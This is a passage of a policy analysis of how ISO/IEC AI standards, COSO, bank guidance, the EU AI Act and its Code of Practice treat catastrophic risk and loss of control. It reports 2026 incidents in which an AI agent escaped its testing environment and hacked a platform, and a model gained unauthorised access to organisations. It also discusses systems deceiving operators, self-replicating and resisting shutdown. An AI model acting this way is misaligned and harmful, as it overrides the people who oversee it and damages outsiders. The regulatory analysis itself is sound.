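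ANSI introduces the guidance with a warning that people are "unable to fully understand, predict, or control" increasingly complex AI systems, but neither list has a separate entry for loss of control. A company worried about a system that resists shutdown could file the problem under automation or new technology, but a company that had never considered the problem would be unlikely to think of it from reading these headings. Terrorists' use of a model to design a virus is even harder to place, because the seven sources concern the system and its surroundings, not its users' aims. The lists are only examples, however, and ISO/IEC 42001 states that its own is not exhaustive.

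### What a company must do for ISO/IEC 42001

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, identical to the international text. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard. The table shows the main requirements and how much each one leaves for the company to decide.

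| Subject | What the company must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Write down what its AI management system covers | Which activities to include |
| Objectives | Set AI objectives, and make them measurable if practicable | What the objectives are |
| Risk criteria | Separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Where the line falls |
| Risk assessment | Identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, then assess the consequences for itself, individuals and societies | Which method to use |
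| Controls | Compare its safeguards with a list of 38 and justify any it leaves out | Which safeguards are necessary |
| Remaining risk | Get management's approval to accept it | Which managers approve it |

The scope matters most, because the other requirements apply only to what falls within it. If the scope covers only part of a company, the word "organisation" in the standard refers to that part alone. An AI developer could therefore include the chatbot it sells and leave out the laboratory where it trains and tests the next model. It would have to state the scope in writing, so a customer who read it could notice the gap. Setting the scope is also difficult for honest companies. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI blurs the roles of developer, provider and user, since one company may hold several of them and others may modify and reuse its model. They found little guidance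 on how to set the scope in such cases, and warn that risks may be overlooked where one organisation's system meets another's.

The objectives then determine which risks a company looks for, because it has to identify those that help or hinder its AI objectives. A lender whose objectives are accuracy, fairness and privacy will look for errors, bias and leaks. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some organisations mainly want to comply with the law, while others have social or economic goals, and that each choice leads to different priorities later. A developer that made "no contribution to mass deaths" an objective would have to look for ways its model might contribute, but the clause on objectives doesn't require it to adopt such an objective.

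None of the 38 reference controls deals specifically with catastrophic risk or loss of control, but several would help. One is a process for staff to report concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals, much as IEEE's superintelligence committee had wanted for researchers. The guidance also lists human oversight and "controllability" among eleven things to consider when developing a system. But a company can exclude a control if it judges the control unnecessary in its own risk assessment, so a poor assessment can justify weak safeguards.

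NIST has a table matching the numbered outcomes in its framework with parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which makes it easier to use both. A company that worked only from this table could easily miss NIST's advice to stop work where catastrophic risks are present, because that advice is not a numbered outcome.

### Where harm to society comes in

A company seeking the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also needs a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies. This gives the company a second way to identify catastrophic risks, one that doesn't depend on its objectives. The assessment has to cover each system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The company must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment.

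The standard's guidance gives examples of effects on society, including greenhouse gas emissions, lost jobs, unequal access to loans, biased criminal justice, interference in elections, and misinformation that leads to unrest. It also mentions national security and malfunctions that kill people, such as those in self-driving cars. For the electricity company in the earlier example, a three-week regional blackout would clearly belong in the assessment, under both health and the economy. A developer could likewise include help with biological weapons as foreseeable misuse. But most of the guidance's examples are harms that had already happened or that people widely expected, and none involves an AI system that people cannot stop.

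The assessment also has limited force. A company must "consider" the results, but it decides what to do about them using its own criteria. It may share them with outsiders "where appropriate", and it defines which outsiders are relevant. A company could therefore carefully assess the risk that a region loses power and never tell the people who live there.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives more detail on how to carry out such an assessment. ISO says it complements the other two standards and focuses on effects on people and society. Its contents list includes unintended uses, system failures, a classification of harms, and thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. An organisation that chose to address catastrophic risk could naturally do so in its threshold for restricted uses.

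In the introduction, the committee named unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental damage and unwanted job losses as its concerns. It also observed that "seemingly benign" systems can have significant effects on society as a whole. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) reproduces this introduction for British readers.

The committee weakened its definition of an impact assessment between 2023 and 2025. In ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), it is a process by which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts, whereas in ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) the organisation only considers them. The change may make little difference in practice, since ISO/IEC 42005 has a clause on measures to address harms, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to meet the older definition.

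The word "foreseeable" probably matters more. Researchers and governments had described loss of control at length by 2025, so a frontier developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. But the developer could still cite experts who consider the danger unrealistic, as the EU's expert group did in its footnote, and an auditor would struggle to prove the developer wrong.

### What an auditor checks, and which developers have certificates

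A company has to audit itself at planned intervals, using people who can be objective and impartial. They check whether its management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether staff follow it. Senior managers must review the results. Before the company can be certified, an auditor from an independent certification body checks much the same things. The auditor reads the scope, the AI policy, the risk criteria, the assessments and the reasons for leaving out any controls, then interviews staff and looks for evidence that they do what the documents describe.

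Suppose a developer spends one afternoon testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and concludes that it could not. The auditor would record a failure if the developer had done no impact assessment. The standard also requires competent testers and a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results", so the auditor can ask about both, and a good auditor might well object to a single afternoon. But the standard sets no minimum test for dangerous capabilities and no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, and the auditor does not test the model independently.

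Several large AI companies have obtained certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one for some of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. A certificate like Anthropic's is evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities, regularly assesses risks and impacts, keeps records, and corrects the problems it finds, but not that its models are safe, that it has found every serious risk, or that an outsider agrees with the amount of risk it accepts.

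The certificate still helps somewhat with catastrophic risk, because a developer with clear responsibilities and good records is more likely to notice a dangerous result and report it to someone who can act. But two developers could hold the same certificate even if one refused to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the other considered that risk acceptable.

### When the harm is larger than the company

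A developer might accept such a chance because it would pay for only a small part of the damage. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, which is a thousandth of the expected loss to society.

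The calculation assumes that the company knows the probability of the disaster and cares only about its average financial loss, and that deaths and other damage can be measured in dollars. It also assumes that the owners have limited liability, so victims cannot claim the owners' houses and savings, and that the disaster doesn't hurt the owners in any other way.

The same cap distorts decisions about safety measures.

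| | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the probability, to 0.05% | $5 billion | At most $5 million |
| Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion | $9 billion | Nothing |

If halving the probability cost $50 million, society would gain a hundred times the cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it. The company's incentive is even weaker in the second row, where a measure that prevented nine-tenths of the damage would be worth nothing to it because the remaining tenth would still bankrupt it. Many of the measures people would want from a developer facing loss of control are of this kind, such as ways to contain a system after it has begun to cause harm.

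The company's risk register would also rank a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine, which has an expected cost of $50 million, above the $10 trillion disaster. Careful, honest managers who ranked risks this way could still spend most of their time on the fine.

Relaxing the assumptions can raise or lower the numbers. If victims could not prove who caused the disaster, the company might pay nothing, so $10 million is a maximum. On the other hand, managers may care about strangers' lives, fear prison, or expect to be among the victims. Many people who run AI companies say they worry about catastrophe, and some surely mean it. But these motives differ from person to person and can weaken when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

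Insurance would help only if it covered the whole loss. A fair premium for that would be $10 billion, the company's entire value, so the company could not afford to release the model. No insurer could pay out $10 trillion anyway, and one that promised to would have the same problem as the company. In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell analysed this kind of situation as the "judgment-proof problem", in which people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

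A company following ISO/IEC 42001 could not ignore the $10 trillion, because it has to assess consequences for society. But the figure could appear in the analysis and then drop out when the company compared the risk with its own criteria. One established way to set such criteria is risk-bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as the risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that measure, a disaster that destroys the company is equally bad whether or not it also destroys half a continent.

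### COSO and the guidance for banks

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five American accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for enterprise risk management that has a similar limit. The 2017 edition defines risk as the possibility that events will affect "the achievement of strategy and business objectives". In 2021, COSO published guidance by staff at the accounting firm Deloitte on applying the framework to AI. A company could use the guidance to ask whether an AI project fits its strategy and who on the board oversees it. But as with ISO 31000, harm to the public counts only if it affects the company's objectives, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 at least requires companies to assess effects on society separately.

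In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. They named financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as the harms. They defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit-scoring model much better than an AI agent that sends emails and moves money.

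The most useful idea in the bank guidance is "effective challenge". The regulators wanted people who had not built a model to criticise it, and to have the incentives, competence and influence to get it changed. An AI developer could apply the same idea to its tests for dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example, a critic with influence might have made the developer test for more than one afternoon.

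Banks must also hold a minimum level of capital set by regulators, a constraint with no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. Regulators set the minimum, rather than leaving it to each bank's appetite for risk, because a bank's failure can cost the public far more than its shareholders can lose. The requirement addresses a smaller version of the capped-loss problem by giving an outsider a say in how much risk is acceptable.

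### The committee behind the standards

All three AI standards come from subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of ISO and the IEC's joint technical committee for information technology. Experts sent by the national bodies draft the texts. ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat, according to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

ISO committees work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. A final draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. These rules favour wording that everybody can accept. A few determined delegations could probably have kept out a passage on loss of control. Members of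 the EU's expert group reportedly tried to do this by threatening to leave. There is no evidence that anyone blocked such a passage in SC 42, and perhaps nobody proposed one.

ISO does not publish its committees' comments and minutes, as NIST did with the letters it received, so it is hard to find out what the committees discussed. BSI, the British standards body, sends the list of organisations on its AI committee only to people who ask for it. ISO doesn't pay the experts on its committees, so their employers usually cover their time, which makes it easier for large companies to take part than for small charities.

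Members of the public can comment through their national standards body. When the Bureau of Indian Standards consulted on ISO/IEC 42001, one person asked for a wider definition of impact assessment that would include effects on organisations. The bureau also received a request for diagrams, and replied that it could take the idea to ISO/IEC if somebody supplied a diagram. India adopted the standard unchanged. A person worried about catastrophic risk would have had to persuade a national committee, which would then have had to persuade the other committees.

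National bodies voted on the final draft between October 6 and December 1, 2023. During the vote, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Many of those countries also had a national body in SC 42. But a final ballot is a poor time to raise a new subject, because members are voting on a finished text.

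The published standard adds one new subject to the ISO/IEC final draft, with the sentence "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." ISO added the same sentence to its other management system standards in early 2024, so the decision probably came from ISO's leadership and not from the AI experts.

### Whether a general process can take in any risk

Defenders of these standards can reply that a general process does not need a list of catastrophes. A company can assess any risk it likes under ISO/IEC 42001, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The same standard has to work for a dental practice with a scheduling assistant and for a frontier developer. A list of particular disasters might have seemed absurd to most users and would soon have gone out of date.

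There is good evidence that the process can cover catastrophic risk. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapted NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of the largest models. They added risks such as help with biological and nuclear weapons, models that deceive people, failures that hit many important systems at once, and loss of control. They also told developers to set limits on acceptable risk, check for catastrophic effects before each major investment or release, and track serious risks that nobody can measure yet. All of these additions fitted into the existing steps.

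But the supplement by Barrett and colleagues is voluntary, and the developers most likely to use it already take catastrophic risk seriously. A general process works well when the organisation running it wants to find the risk. The capped-loss example shows why a company may not want to find it, or may find it and give it little weight.

The sentence on climate change suggests a compromise. Every company has to consider the question, and an auditor can check that it did, but the company reaches its own conclusion. A dental practice can simply answer no. A similar sentence on catastrophic risk would take the dental practice a minute, but a frontier developer would have to defend its answer to the auditor. The developer would still set its own limit on how much risk to accept.

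## The EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the development, sale and use of AI. Unlike NIST's framework or the ISO standards, it is mandatory for the companies it covers, including foreign developers that sell in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission counts loss of control among these.

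The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them over nearly three years of negotiation. Most companies that use AI will deal mainly with an older part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants and has no specific provision for catastrophic risk.

### A product safety law for AI

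The Commission modelled the AI Act on existing EU laws for toys, machinery and medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer states what its product is for, checks it against safety requirements for that use, and then puts it on sale with a mark of conformity.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) applied the same approach to "risks of specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels:

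- unacceptable, such as social scoring by public authorities, which the Commission wanted to ban
- high, such as marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, which companies could do if they met requirements on data, risk management and human oversight
- limited, such as chatbots, which would have to tell people that they were talking to a machine
- minimal, such as spam filters, with no new duties

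The high-risk level covered stand-alone systems listed in an annex and safety components of products that already needed an outside check (Library of Congress, 2021). The classification depended on a system's intended purpose.

Regulating AI by use makes sense because the same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and only the second use needs much supervision. This approach would also spare most companies new paperwork.

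But a language model that writes poems, fixes software and answers medical questions has no single purpose to look up in the annex. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes intended purpose as a poor fit for products like ChatGPT. If a hospital turned such a model into a tool for sorting emergency patients, the hospital would take on the duties for a high-risk system, and the model's developer might have none. Yet the hospital could not inspect the training data or retrain the model.

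Catastrophic risk fits the scheme even less well. A model's capabilities might allow it to help someone make a virus or to escape its developer's control, even if no customer intended either result. Neither would appear on a list of purposes.

### From no rules to a separate chapter

The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, both had to approve the Act. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents their positions alongside the Commission's text.

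| Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to it |
| Council draft, November 2021 | None, unless someone uses the system for a high-risk purpose |
| Council draft, May 2022 | Some of the high-risk duties, if the system may have high-risk uses |
| Council position, December 2022 | Similar, but a developer can avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses |
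| Parliament position, June 2023 | Risk reduction for every "foundation model", whatever its use |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation for most models, and risk reduction for the most capable |

Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and wrote the first of these drafts. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), Slovenia reasoned that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". This followed logically from the Commission's approach, under which a system without a purpose had no risk level and therefore no duties. Because the draft stated the exclusion explicitly, critics could easily find and attack it.

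The Slovenian draft narrowed the Act in other ways. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* notes that the draft defined AI by its pursuit of "human defined objectives", wording that the OECD later dropped. In a progress report, the Council of the EU called the explicit exclusion of national security the main change to the proposal's scope.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion that May. Its draft covered systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Council of the EU's *French compromise proposal* (2022) cited the complexity of the AI supply chain as a reason to clarify who was responsible for what. Coverage now depended on how a system could be used rather than on its intended purpose. But only uses on the list of high-risk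 purposes counted, so the draft still left out any danger missing from that list.

The governments' common position of December 2022 also allowed a developer to avoid the duties by stating in its instructions, in good faith, that customers must not use the system for any high-risk purpose. The ministers approved the position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The text the Parliament adopted in June 2023 required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers also had to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility", a word IEEE's superintelligence committee had used for systems that let people shut them down and modify them. It is unclear whether the Parliament meant the same thing or just wanted errors to be correctable. The word does not appear among the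 duties in the final Act.

The two sides then had to agree on one text. For their fourth round of talks, in October 2023, the Council of the EU listed foundation models as one of two topics on which they still had to find agreement. The subject was still open before the fifth round in December (Council of the EU, 2023). The two sides reached a deal on December 8 after three days of talks.

### Lobbying for and against the new rules

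In the spring of 2022, OpenAI asked NIST to make alignment a guiding principle. That September, it gave EU officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023. A company can consistently favour voluntary attention to alignment and oppose legal duties it considers badly aimed. But OpenAI's position on the EU rules would have left the risks from alignment failures largely to its own judgement.

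Google and Microsoft wanted the main duties to fall on whoever applied a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, described their efforts in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). The companies' argument is reasonable for ordinary harms, since a hospital knows its patients and the developer does not. It works badly for loss of control, because only the developer can change how the model behaves and there may be no customer involved.

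The Future of Life Institute, which had also lobbied NIST, took the other side. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that the Act should cover these systems and place duties on their developers, who could meet them more easily than the smaller companies that built on their work. This argument gave European politicians an economic reason to agree, whatever they thought of existential risk.

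Researchers who worked on present-day harms wanted much the same rules for different reasons. In April 2023, more than 50 experts and organisations backed a brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, entitled *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. They worried about bias, privacy and the concentration of power, and objected to the Council's position, which allowed developers to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Two weeks earlier, one of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had criticised the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development because she thought it distracted from harm that was already happening. Scepticism about AGI had helped to push long-term risk out of the EU expert group's text, but disagreement about AGI did not stop the two camps from wanting the same models covered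 by the Act.

The strongest late opposition came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France and Germany had AI start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both argued against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral.

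Industry had better access to the Commission than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Still, industry did not get what it had asked for in 2022, since the final Act regulates the models themselves. It may have had more effect on how many models are subject to the stricter rules. The Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks, but the final Act requires this only of those whose models pose systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the talks, also exempted openly published models from most of the rules, which would have suited Mistral. In the final Act, this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

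Narrowing the duties this way did not necessarily weaken the treatment of catastrophic risk. Few small models could cause a catastrophe, and a regulator with limited staff can watch ten developers more closely than a thousand.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, contains the legal definitions. The Act defines risk almost exactly as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, by harm and not by a company's objectives. A systemic risk has to meet three further conditions:

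1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

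The third condition fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model, which is the problem the Berkeley researchers had described to NIST. It fits a laboratory accident less well, because a model that escapes before anyone has bought it has no value chain to spread through. The first condition is also relative to the most advanced models. A model that can help design a virus in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, but by then it may be too far behind the most advanced models to meet the condition.

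Lawmakers gave examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. The examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

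That phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before the deal. The recital omits the declaration's warning of "catastrophic" harm. Instead, it describes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", and it lists bias and disinformation alongside weapons and self-replication. Systemic risk is therefore a broader and milder idea than catastrophic risk. Unlike with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, though, a developer can't reasonably deny that loss of control is covered.

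### The computing threshold and the developers' duties

Measuring a model's capabilities is difficult, so lawmakers added a simpler test. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25, operations. With 10,000 chips each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, this would take about a month.

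A developer knows the result of this test before training begins, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. If the computing needed for the same abilities fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need about 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. The Commission can update the threshold and designate models below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act as amended up to July 2026.

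Every developer of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must also write technical documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
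- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

Like the voluntary frameworks, the Act does not state how much risk is too much. Under the Act, however, a public authority can disagree with the developer's judgment.

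### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act states the four duties in a few lines, which give a developer little idea of what to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Bengio and Anderljung had asked NIST in 2022 to restore its passage on catastrophic risk.

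The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists possible causes of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

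A developer following the Code would deal with loss of control roughly as follows. It writes down several risk levels in advance, defined mainly by what a model can do, such as copying itself to an outside server without help. It tests the new model for these abilities and for tendencies such as deceiving its operators, and normally brings in outside evaluators as well. It then decides, with a margin for error, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report explaining the decision.

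The Code requires companies to look for catastrophic risks, whereas NIST only advised them to stop work if they noticed one. Companies still define the risk levels and decide what is acceptable, but they must justify both to an outside regulator with legal powers.

Signatories must also say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks companies to assign responsibilities, but an auditor could approve them even if nobody were assigned the risk of loss of control.

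In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts kept loss of control as a compulsory subject but moved large-scale discrimination to a list that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. This reversed the earlier disputes, because some advocates of work on present-day harms were now in the position that the Future of Life Institute had been in with NIST.

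Signing the Code is voluntary. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

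The Code may also be temporary, because developers can rely on it only until a European harmonised standard for these duties exists. A standards committee would then have to decide again how to treat loss of control, probably under consensus rules much like ISO's.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, gain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

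The risk of a fine changes the calculation for the $10 billion company in the earlier example. That company would not spend $50 million to halve the probability of a disaster, because the measure was worth at most $5 million to it. If its turnover is $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million, and the company could owe it even if no disaster had happened. Paying for the measure then makes financial sense if skipping it carries more than about a 30% chance of the maximum fine, and that chance depends largely on how likely the Commission is to notice.

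The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explicitly names loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm that developers must address, and refers to recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

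Two incidents from the summer soon tested the rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, the Commission was still gathering information on how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

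It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, and lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the Act. But the Act also requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. The answer matters more for loss of control than for most risks, because a model that breaks out of a test can do damage before anyone sells it, whereas a biased hiring tool does no harm until an employer uses it.

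The Commission's scientific advisory panel of 60 specialists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members also include Raja Chatila, who chaired IEEE's ethics project when it published its guide without the superintelligence chapter.

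Staffing may be the tighter constraint. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

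### High-risk systems and their standards

Few companies train models with 10^25 operations. An electricity company that wants AI to switch parts of the grid on and off is more likely to face the high-risk rules, which cover safety components in the supply of electricity. A component counts if its failure would endanger people or property, so the switching system seems to qualify.

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the supplier of such a system must identify known and foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" when customers use it for its intended purpose. A fuller version from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the supplier must evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse. The article covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information.

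A regional blackout that kills patients would clearly be a risk to health and safety, so the rules can cover a catastrophe if it results from an ordinary failure. But they contain nothing specific about the number of victims and don't require an assessment of whether a system might act against its operators. The Act requires human oversight, including a stop button or something similar, but like the expert group's assessment list, it doesn't cover the possibility that a system might interfere with the button.

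The electricity company has lighter duties than its supplier. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, but lawmakers exempted critical infrastructure from that requirement.

Most suppliers will probably work from harmonised standards instead of the Act itself, because following one gives a company a legal presumption that it complies. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

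The committee could not adopt ISO's texts unchanged. In a 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre explained that international standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 concentrate on risks to an organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act concerns risks to people. The European standards should therefore close one gap, because a supplier will not be able to leave a risk of death out of its assessment on the grounds that it doesn't affect the business.

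The standards are unlikely to close the other gap. The Commission's request for a risk management standard followed Article 9 in covering health, safety and fundamental rights, and did not list catastrophic risk or loss of control as separate subjects. A committee could add them, but suppliers would gain little from following the extra clauses because the legal presumption of conformity covers only what the Act requires. Lawmakers had put loss of control in the chapter on general-purpose models, and the standards for other AI systems follow that division.

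This leaves a gap between the two sets of rules. A developer may judge its model safe enough in general without knowing that a customer will connect it to a power grid. The grid company's supplier knows about the connection but has no specific duty to ask whether the model might resist control.

The high-risk rules are also late. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The EU moved the rules' start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models.

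## What NIST added after 2023

In its framework of January 2023, NIST advised organisations to stop work where catastrophic risks are present but gave them little help in finding such risks. It has since written several supplements that solve part of this problem by covering people who deliberately use AI to make weapons or attack computers. The supplements have much less on loss of control, which is not among the twelve risks in the one on generative AI. NIST probably came closest to addressing loss of control in October 2026, with advice on rogue AI agents for the organisations that train and test them.

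### Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden told NIST to write a companion to its AI risk framework that covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He also told NIST to write guidelines for AI developers, especially those building "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build products on.

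The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) reproduces the order's definition. A model is dual-use if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples:

1. making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
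2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
3. evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The third example is close to loss of control, so an official American definition now included the subject alongside nuclear weapons. The definition also depends on what a model can do rather than its intended purpose, so a developer could not avoid it by telling customers not to build weapons. But it covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so a smaller model with the same abilities would not count.

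President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Companies could keep using NIST's finished supplement, which had always been voluntary. The revocation affected unfinished work more, although the guidelines for developers also had a basis in an act of Congress and a 2024 presidential memorandum on national security.

### The Generative AI Profile and its twelve risks

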